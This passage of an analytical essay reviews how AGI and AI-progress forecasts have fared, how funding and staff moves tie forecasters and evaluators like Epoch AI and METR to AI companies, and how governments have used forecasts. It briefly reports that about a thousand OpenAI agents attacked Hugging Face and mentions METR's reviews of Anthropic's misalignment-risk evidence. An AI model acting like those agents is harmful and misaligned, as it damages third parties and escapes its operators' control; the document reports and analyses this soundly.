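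AI could also have a substantial effect on safety even if growth were slow. Jones points out that weak links may delay AI's benefits while bringing some dangers closer. Increasing output requires improving nearly every link in the chain, but someone who wants to do harm only has to break one, for example by using an AI that is superhuman at software to hack the financial system.

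## How accurate the forecasts have been

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI in 2030 or 2050. Astral Codex Ten says that a date in the 2050s, such as the one Cotra's 2020 report centred on, is no longer plausible, but this is mainly a comparison of an old forecast with newer ones. Shorter-range forecasts are easier to check. Hundreds of people have made numerical forecasts of test scores, company revenue and other figures that anyone can now look up.

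### Forecasts for the end of 2025

In late 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited its readers to make forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI worked with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyse the 421 responses. Most respondents had some experience in AI, though few had more than five years. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and 90 percent expected it by 2040, far earlier than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did.

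| Question | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research engineering (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real faults in Python software | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
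| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, with errors in both directions. They were least accurate on Cybench, where some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because a high score suggests that a model is good at hacking.

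The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24 percent, which was already above the median forecast of earlier respondents, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. Later respondents forecast scores that were too high, and the overall median fell between the two groups.

Revenue was the biggest surprise. The survey's starting figure was out of date, which explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion. Cotra, who came third out of the 421 respondents, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

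Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result. The result fell within about 81 percent of the ranges for the five benchmarks, but only 58 percent of those for revenue. These respondents judged the uncertainty in benchmark scores well but were overconfident about revenue.

Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimates were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Epoch AI counts the weapons forecast as an underestimate, because many respondents had doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help. But events with a 30 percent chance happen fairly often, and a company can raise its own rating as a precaution.

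### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested forecasters over a longer period. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
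| Score reached on MMLU, knowledge of many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. A general tendency to expect little change can't fully explain this, because the same people overestimated progress in green technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

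The experts had an advantage on the AI questions, but not in the overall score for all 38 questions. Their advantage on AI is relevant to forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but it is based on four outcomes that all depended on the same improvement in language models.

The typical participant also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant, but still didn't beat extending the trend. This is some evidence for the methods METR and Epoch AI use, at least over two or three years.

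### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has checked its own scenario, AI 2027, against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the actual pace of progress with the pace in each of the scenario's numerical predictions. In February 2026, they estimated that overall progress had been about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted.

They turned this into a forecast by stretching the scenario's calendar. AI reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027 in the story, 32 months after publication:

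32 months ÷ 0.65 ≈ 49 months

That gives mid-2029. The date depends heavily on how the grader averages the predictions:

| Method of averaging in February 2026 | Pace | Superintelligence, if that pace continues |
|---|---|---|
| Average the categories of prediction | 58–66% | Spring to late 2029 |
| Mean of the 15 individual predictions | 75% | Late 2028 |
| Median of the 15 individual predictions | 84% | Mid-2028 |

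Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which had grown mostly on schedule, so averaging the predictions individually gives compute nearly half the weight. The AI Futures Project preferred to average the categories because it was less sure about what compute would achieve than about how much of it companies would have. It also expected compute and staff to grow more slowly in future, so it estimated a later date for superintelligence than simply stretching the original timeline would give.

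With data up to July 2026, the pace rose to about 75 percent, with different methods giving 70 to 90 percent. Part of the rise may come from a change in the list of predictions, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Lifland and colleagues dropped old predictions about benchmarks for mid-2025 and compute for late 2025. One of the dropped benchmark predictions was badly wrong. The scenario had SWE-Bench Verified scores rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent.

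### Can forecasters grade themselves?

Forecasters who grade their own work can choose what counts as the prediction. METR's 80 percent time horizon grew at 104 percent of the pace in a typical run of the original model that matched the scenario's dates. It grew at only 66 percent of the pace shown by the faulty curve on the graph that the project had shared widely. The project reported both figures, but an outsider who had seen only the graph would reasonably have used the lower one.

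AI's contribution to AI research scored lowest, having moved at only 17 percent of the predicted pace. A post on the blog Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast, since the scenario's later events all depend on it. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had set the starting point too high because they had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025, but they thought its contribution had since grown at about the expected rate.

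They explained the number in their reply, but it measured little because nobody had observed the contribution directly at either date. Nine months later, after METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

The descriptive predictions are even easier to grade generously. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of them to be on schedule, but acknowledged that some were already true when they published the scenario. The scenario also has companies updating their models "frequently" but gives no rate. A reader replying to the AI Futures Project objected to its verdict that AI's ability to help make biological weapons was "on track". The verdict relied on the companies' safety ratings, and Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the need for stricter protections.

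There is little sign that the authors inflated their results. In February they chose the averaging method that gave the lowest score, and they listed clear misses. For example, the scenario had a leader three to nine months ahead, but the best American companies were at most two months apart. China merges its AI projects in the scenario but had not done so by August 2026. An outside review from autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was more favorable. It put reality about a month behind the scenario after six months, a pace of roughly 83 percent.

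A pace below 100 percent can still be faster than the scenario's authors expected, because the scenario was faster than their median forecasts. One of them, replying to *My AI Predictions for 2027*, described it as roughly an 80th-percentile forecast for speed. The scenario reaches a superhuman coder after 23 months. Kokotajlo's median of 2028 was about 39 months away, equivalent to a pace of 59 percent, and Lifland's median of 2030 was equivalent to about 37 percent. Even the February score was higher than both.

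The more serious limit is that the grades cover only the early part of the story. Most of its major events come in 2027, when automated research suddenly speeds up progress. Someone who thought that speedup would never happen could have made nearly the same predictions for 2025.

### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours and sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened over 18 months. Todd concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did better. Todd had predicted faster progress than most but still underestimated it.

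| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
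| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Todd: 7% by end of 2027 | September 2026 |

Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd thinks they were only slightly so. Someone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well. "Slightly" is a generous description, since 18 months is three times as long as six. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, a leader's prediction of AGI in three years would mean three to nine years.

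Several of the questions Todd chose don't close until the end of 2026 or later, and a comparison made before they close will find more underestimates than overestimates even if forecasters are unbiased. A forecast that is too low is proven wrong as soon as AI passes the predicted level, but one that is too high can't be proven wrong until the deadline. For example, Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high, but that question was still open in October.

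The questions also lean towards mathematics, programming and revenue, where AI advanced fastest. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, but this success gets much less space than the failures. Forecasters also disagreed much more than the medians show. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60 percent on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems by 2030, though the typical forecast was far lower.

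These problems weaken the claim about "almost everyone", but the basic finding holds. A score of 94 percent on FrontierMath is far above a forecast of 32 percent, whichever deadline is used. The main exception is the AI Digest's respondents, whose forecasts were about right on FrontierMath and too high on SWE-Bench Verified. They already expected rapid progress, and many of them answered just after o3's results had shown how quickly scores could jump.

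Forecasters have not always underestimated progress. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the milestones in the 2016 AI Impacts survey and judged the researchers' forecasts "just right" overall. An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in compute, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. For 2025, the AI Digest's respondents forecast benchmark scores well but revenue very poorly. Readers therefore can't correct for a consistent bias by moving every forecast earlier by the same amount.

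### Why forecasters make the same mistakes

Todd traces many of the errors in early 2025 to uncertainty about whether AI's faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Anyone who hedged in the same way was wrong on every benchmark at once.

The superforecasters in the tournament may have made one large mistake about AI rather than four, because the four AI outcomes may have been related. If faster progress in language models made all four likely together, their joint probability could have been as high as 2.3 percent, the smallest of the superforecasters' four probabilities. Multiplying the four gives about 1 in 32,000, which would mean an extreme failure, but that calculation is valid only if the outcomes were independent.

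AGI forecasters also use the same data. Kokotajlo and colleagues call METR's time horizons the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extended the same measurements to month-long tasks and got a date about four years away. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative of real work, both forecasts are wrong in the same direction. Cotra's and Davidson's models had already shared a mistake, since both used a rate of algorithmic progress that was far too low.

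In August 2026, Kokotajlo noticed that adjusting the *AI 2027* timeline to 75 percent of its original pace put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. This was close to the dates from the project's three other methods, so he moved the forecast a month earlier. But the agreement adds little new evidence, because the pace score is partly an average of growth in time horizons, research speed-ups and revenue, and the other methods use much the same data.

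FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* plots the AGI dates of 15 well-known forecasters, including a few company leaders and the Metaculus community. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, several chose later dates, and only Todd chose an earlier one. From January to April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. Some of this shared movement is reasonable, because good forecasters should respond to the same news. But they also read one another's work, and some adjust their numbers out of respect for colleagues' judgement.

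A standard formula from statistics gives the value of a group whose errors are correlated. If *n* forecasts are equally accurate and every pair has an error correlation of *ρ*, their average is as good as the average of this many independent forecasts:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Nobody knows *ρ*, the correlation between forecasters' errors, for AGI forecasts. If it were 0.5, 15 forecasters would provide about as much information as 1.9 independent ones, and adding more people with the same correlation could never raise that figure above 2. Asking one person who uses different evidence would help more than asking ten more who rely on METR's graph.

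### From short-term accuracy to AGI dates

A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on estimates of how fast AI is improving and how far it still has to go. Short-term questions test the estimate of speed but barely test the estimate of distance. Ege Erdil expects AGI to take decades and Lifland expects it much sooner, but they disagree less about how quickly benchmark scores will rise than about how much progress toward AGI those scores represent.

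In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. One year of benchmarks and 38 resolved questions may be too little data to detect a modest relationship, but neither record is enough to tell whose AGI dates to trust.

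Results can still undermine the reasons behind a forecast date. A researcher who predicted that AGI would come late because AI would need decades to solve famous mathematics problems no longer has that reason. AI's progress in mathematics does much less to weaken a late forecast based on the belief that AI can't learn on the job or that robots will stay clumsy.

Revenue measures AI's usefulness more directly, and even people who expected rapid progress underestimated revenue. It is an imperfect measure, because customers can pay for help with many small tasks long before AI can do a whole job. Revenue of $100 billion a year is also only about a thousandth of world output, so it could grow many times over without showing whether the forecasts of explosive economic growth are right.

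## Funding, shared staff and independence from AI companies

Forecasters who use the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Many of them also share funders, and some have worked for one another or for the AI companies whose progress they predict. These ties matter when outsiders can't check the evidence behind a forecast and have to trust the people who saw it, though the ties don't make the forecast wrong.

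### Who pays for the research

Coefficient Giving is the most important funder. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it produced Cotra's and Davidson's models, and it now supplies nearly all of Epoch AI's donations. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists each donation of $70,000 or more. The grants from Coefficient Giving add up as follows:

| Year | Grants to Epoch AI |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $2.0 million |
| 2023 | $7.1 million |
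| 2024 | $4.1 million |
| 2025 | $8.6 million |
| 2026 | $26.1 million |

The $47.8 million is about 96 percent of the donations for which Epoch AI lists an amount. Nearly half of it came in a single grant in October 2026. The next largest donors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, have each given less than $700,000. A funder in this position can influence the field without asking for particular results, because it decides which researchers can afford to continue.

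Epoch AI also does paid work for AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as for governments and investment firms. It says it charges at least as much as industry consultants would, discloses any company sponsorship and, before taking a contract, considers whether it will keep full editorial independence. It invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks so it will have more money if AI becomes very important. That is a sensible hedge, but it gives Epoch AI a financial interest in the industry it measures.

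METR has a wider range of donors and a stricter rule about who can fund it. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. Its first large grant, which it shared with RAND, came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes the award. Other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute.

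METR's links to Coefficient Giving are mostly indirect. Gyges, a blogger who is very critical of METR, reports in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

Gyges points out that Coefficient Giving's main funders are also investors in Anthropic. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) expects defenders to reply that some of these donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. That would remove the personal profit, but the money available for grants would still rise and fall with Anthropic's value.

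### Moves between forecasters and companies

People have moved in both directions, and also between the nonprofits themselves.

| Person | Forecasting work | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | *AI 2027* | OpenAI to the AI Futures Project, 2024 |
| Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil | The Direct Approach and GATE | Epoch AI to the start-up Mechanize, April 2025 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Defined transformative AI and led Open Philanthropy | To Anthropic, 2025 |
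| Joe Carlsmith | Estimated the brain's computation | Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, 2025 |
| Ajeya Cotra | Biological anchors | Coefficient Giving to METR, by 2026 |
| Tom Cunningham | Contributed to METR's risk assessments | OpenAI to METR, by May 2026 |

Mechanize aims to automate all work, and its founders left Epoch AI the month after GATE forecast enormous economic growth from automation. They had an obvious reason to believe that forecast, since their careers were about to depend on it. This doesn't mean the business interest shaped all of their views. Erdil still expects AGI to take decades, though a shorter timeline would appeal more to investors.

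Kokotajlo left the industry with knowledge from OpenAI that most outsiders lack. Karnofsky now works for Anthropic, whose progress he used to pay others to forecast, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Outside forecasters may still have shares or friends at a company they left, and any who hope to join one have a reason to avoid offending it.

Bak-Coleman (2026) found in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company. METR disclosed the talks but still answered "No" to the question about conflicting employment on its official checklist, which comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations. The checklist covers only staff who work for the company while evaluating it, so Cunningham's move from OpenAI didn't appear in the checklist for a METR report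 that covered OpenAI. The journal PNAS requires its contributors to report competing interests from the previous 48 months.

These gaps in the rules don't show that anyone changed a finding. METR's conflict-of-interest policy sets a better test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Negotiating a job with the company under review comes close to failing that test.

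### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The clearest case of dependence on a company involves FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that several forecasters used to test their predictions. Epoch AI built it under a contract with OpenAI. Sarma and colleagues recount that OpenAI paid for the work and had access to most of the problems and their solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't learn this until OpenAI announced its o3 model's score in December 2024.

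Because of the secrecy, contributors couldn't decide whether to help a company that might benefit from their work, and readers of the o3 announcement hadn't been told beforehand that OpenAI held answers to the test. Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025 that it should have pushed harder to tell contributors, and said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Outsiders couldn't confirm that OpenAI kept to this agreement, but OpenAI's access to the answers isn't evidence that it used them.

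The o3 score raised later forecasts in the AI Digest's survey, so an inflated score would have inflated those forecasts too. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain much of AI's progress in mathematics, because in 2026 AI solved famous open problems that had no existing solutions to leak.

Epoch AI now promises to disclose industry sponsorship and data-access agreements. This addresses the secrecy but not the financial tie to OpenAI, which paid Epoch in 2026 to audit FrontierMath's data and to produce a program that checks answers to a new set of open problems. Money for such work is also available from other funders, as Schmidt Sciences paid for the pilot of the new set and Coefficient Giving gave $70,000 to improve the original benchmark.

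Sarma and colleagues describe a similar episode in which Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model to a public leaderboard. They also cite research showing that outside tests often give substantially lower scores than developers report. Forecasters who extrapolate from companies' own figures may therefore start too high.

### METR's access to companies

METR doesn't charge for its assessments, but companies give it free use of their models. METR's head wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that several companies provide this access even when METR isn't evaluating their models. METR calls the amount of free access significant and uses it for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

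Gyges objects that tokens are the main product AI companies sell, so free tokens are effectively payment. The objection is weakest for tokens METR uses to test the company's own model, because an evaluator needs access to whatever it evaluates. It is stronger for tokens used in general research and engineering, which METR would otherwise have to pay for.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. In the same announcement, Anthropic gave METR employee-like access, which included company equipment and workspace for six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

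Direct payment would create a stronger tie. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

What METR can publish depends on the terms of each project. Two of its reports on Anthropic from autumn 2026 had quite different terms:

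| Report | Anthropic's rights | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Review of misalignment risks, October | Veto publication or redact any part | Redacted nothing |
| Assessment of research speed, November | Redact any non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The right to redact removed far more than the right to veto, though a veto sounds worse. This is probably because METR had seen more in the November review, when its team had extensive internal data, much of it commercially sensitive. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal risk report. Deeper access therefore gave METR better evidence, but the public could check less of it.

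METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still have to trust METR's estimate.

METR's record gives some reason to trust it. METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 and agreed that the risk in question was very low, but found that the company's evidence didn't adequately support this conclusion. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues called the next report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic gave METR more access after the first of these criticisms, so METR evidently didn't have to flatter the company to keep its access.

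This record is less reassuring about METR's assessments of the speed of AI progress than about its assessments of safety. A company doesn't welcome criticism of its safety report, but a finding that its research has sped up might please investors. Chan and Huamani note that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's November assessment came out. There is no sign that METR wanted to help the sale, but its willingness to criticise Anthropic's safety evidence doesn't show whether it would resist pressure to report faster progress.

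### A small community

Critics also object to how closely forecasters are connected to one another. Bak-Coleman traces many evaluation groups to money from effective altruism and cites Page Hedley's career as an example. Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, directed the AI programme at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute and now runs an evaluation group called Guidelight. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

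Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil or tobacco companies had similar ties to the groups that assess them. The comparison is useful for judging public trust, but the likely direction of bias is less clear for AI forecasts. A tobacco company wants research to find its product harmless. Some AI investors may profit from forecasts of rapid progress, and donors who worry about AI may find the same forecasts persuasive for different reasons. A forecast that AGI will take a century gives both groups less reason to fund more research.

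Shared beliefs can affect the field without anyone distorting a result. People who think AGI might come soon are more likely to want to study it, to impress funders who agree with them and to accept arguments their colleagues find convincing. They also cite one another. METR's *Why donate?* describes its time-horizon research as central to forecasts of when AI will have transformative effects, and most of those forecasts come from groups close to METR.

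In November 2026, the AI Futures Project and Cotra, who works at METR, both based new estimates on METR's study of Anthropic. Nikola Jurkovic, who had helped write the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*, was on METR's staff by then. A reader of all three publications might count three sources, but the central measurement came from one study.

Outside replication could correct for this, but Sarma and colleagues find very little of it. They write that single teams or individuals produce most of the influential models, and that independent researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. Cotra's report drew thoughtful criticism but no competing research programme.

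Forecasters can answer that they publish their models and code and outsiders such as titotal, Crox, and Nguyen and Fithian have checked their work. These checks were valuable, but they also support the criticism, because titotal found the error in the *AI 2027* code only after the forecast had become famous, and nobody had a duty to look for it.

The community also disagrees in public. The AI Futures Project publishes each forecaster's dates separately and explains why they change, and Epoch AI and Forethought have argued about whether a shortage of chips would prevent an intelligence explosion. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and use the same data often reach very different conclusions. These disagreements are good evidence against simple groupthink about dates, but weaker evidence against groupthink about assumptions that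 nearly everyone shares, such as the value of measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can complete.

Another reply is that few other funders were interested. Governments now pay for some of the work, but judging by its accounts, Epoch AI would be far smaller without Coefficient Giving. The lack of other funders explains this dependence and makes it hard to blame the researchers, but readers still have to take the dependence into account.

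### RAND's proposals

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They want universities, governments, civil society and international partnerships to build permanent teams that test influential models. Spreading the work across several institutions would protect it if one lost its funding or independence. They also want funders such as the US National Science Foundation to bring in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, who might question assumptions that current forecasters share.

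Proposals for benchmarks include clearer disclosure of funding, new questions every month, and secret test sets controlled by organisations outside the AI companies. These rules would have prevented most of the problem with FrontierMath.

RAND is part of the same network. Its report thanks Cotra and Kokotajlo for feedback, but also Narayanan, who disagrees with both. The report names RAND, METR and Epoch AI among the organisations already doing the independent evaluation that it recommends funders expand. The recommendations are still sensible, but a government that followed them by giving these groups more money would make them less reliant on donors without adding many new points of view.

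More funding also wouldn't release the data that companies keep private. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards if it relies on opaque judgement, even though her own employer often has to publish judgements based on private evidence. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies give regulators or independent evaluators records of how much AI contributes to the companies' research, perhaps through a trusted consortium. They think voluntary commitments or agreements arranged by governments could establish this sharing. Gyges doubts that voluntary access can provide real oversight, because a company can withdraw it at any time.

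## How governments, the press and the public have used the forecasts

Politicians, officials and journalists have often cited AGI forecasts since 2025. Very few have said that a forecast changed what they did, and claims about the forecasts' influence tend to be stronger than the evidence supports.

### What JD Vance said

In May 2025, Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo about *AI 2027* for a New York Times podcast (*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, 2025). Later that month, Douthat interviewed JD Vance, the US vice-president. While describing his worries about AI, including a world in which no bank account is secure, Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He added that he hadn't listened to the podcast. Mowshowitz reprints this exchange in *AI #117*.

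Vance didn't name the paper, but it was almost certainly *AI 2027*. Later accounts are more definite than he was. Axios' *First look* (2026) states as fact that he read it, and Marcus writes in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Vance mentioned it by name.

Reading the scenario doesn't seem to have persuaded Vance of its timeline. In the same interview he expected "a relatively slow pace of change" at work, with truck drivers keeping their jobs and getting more sleep. His view is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast than to Kokotajlo's. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

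Mowshowitz found this answer encouraging because it left open the possibility of a pause that China joined. Vance didn't dismiss the idea, but his answer is evidence only that he had thought about the problem.

### Testimony in the Senate

Kokotajlo himself later told a Senate subcommittee, on 30 September 2026, that he guessed there was about a 50 percent chance of companies automating AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

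One was much more transparency. About a thousand OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer, and OpenAI gave METR six days on its premises to investigate. Kokotajlo said there had been other such incidents that METR wasn't allowed to examine.

He also wanted companies to move computing power away from AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic are thought to spend about half of theirs on it, and Kokotajlo suggested 10 percent as an example. The formulas for research progress give a rough idea of what this fivefold cut would do. If compute has a weight of 0.45, as in Greenblatt's formula, and labour doesn't change, software progress slows by a factor of:

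5^0.45 ≈ 2.1

With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds, research slows by a factor of 2.9. The slowdown could be larger in practice, because some of this compute runs the AI systems that do the research, so the cut would also reduce labour. The policy's benefit therefore depends on the same disputed weight as the speed of takeoff.

Six weeks after the hearing, following METR's study of Anthropic, Kokotajlo and his colleagues updated the forecast he had given the senators. They said that AI able to automate AI research would probably arrive in 2027.

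### Official assessments

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and the British government publishes, is the most prominent official summary of the research. It doesn't give a date for AGI. The 2026 edition reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. It treated slower, steady and much faster progress up to 2030 as plausible. The fastest case depended on AI speeding up AI research.

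The report's contributors, as listed in Chan and colleagues' references, include Davidson, Ho and Hadshar, but also Kapoor, Narayanan and the economist Daron Acemoglu. A group with such different views was unlikely to agree on a year, and a range of scenarios is probably the most they could all endorse.

The report came out in February 2026 and was soon out of date. By May, METR had measured a time horizon of just over three hours at 80 percent success, about six times the half-hour figure. In September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) still cited the report's finding that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. The report was too early to cover the Hugging Face attack, which doesn't refute that finding but was relevant to judging the risk in September.

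Governments have also written their own scenarios. In 2023, Britain's Government Office for Science described five scenarios for AI in 2030, including one in which the technology disappoints. In 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published scenarios for 2030 that range from stalled progress to rapid acceleration. Both sets are planning tools, and it is hard to trace any particular policy to them.

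### Planning without a date

Sarma and colleagues think governments should prepare for AGI much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001. The planners don't have to agree on how likely such an event is. They only have to decide that it is plausible, would matter a great deal and would take preparation. A government can likewise hire technical experts and learn to test AI systems without choosing between forecasts of AGI in 2030 and in 2050.

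People who favour acting early often argue that preparing too late is worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues accept this only in part. Early regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and it can discourage research whose lost benefits can never be measured. Taken to extremes, the argument can also justify almost any spending, because the money might always prevent some catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues therefore match each kind of policy to its own evidence.

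| Policy | What should determine its timing |
|---|---|
| Security and safety measures | What AI can do in tests, before its release |
| Research funding and infrastructure | Nothing; it should continue under any timeline |
| Help for workers | Observed effects on jobs and wages, with the programmes built in advance |

RAND also suggests events that should make a government reconsider any plan that assumes a long timeline, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help or substantially automating more than half of AI research. By November 2026, METR had found AI finishing tasks of about one working week. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research work done by AI with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August. Anthropic chose that measure, and it may not match what RAND meant, but AI got much closer to both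 thresholds within a year.

Sarma and colleagues want such events to start a review rather than an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that researchers designed to stay difficult for years, and policy didn't change dramatically after any of these. People argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can specify beforehand. Their approach is realistic, but a government can easily ignore a trigger that only starts a review.

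The advice from Sarma and colleagues is least useful if the shortest timelines are right. They acknowledge that many of the institutions they recommend won't be ready if AGI arrives within one to four years. Annual assessments would also be too slow, so they want governments to follow several indicators continuously.

Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts because an official who reads that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still can't tell whether a given policy would make it more or less likely. They recommend asking conditional questions instead, such as how a timeline would change under a particular investment plan or treaty.

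RAND also runs exercises, called *Infinite Potential*, in which participants act out a response to an AI crisis. It published lessons from a "cyber surprise" scenario in March 2026. Such exercises can show officials which decisions they might face and who would have to make them, but they can't measure how likely the crisis is. A vivid exercise may lead people to overestimate that likelihood.

### Requests from researchers and company staff

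In September 2026, Chan and colleagues asked governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. They call the evidence for one preliminary but think the stakes justify acting on it.

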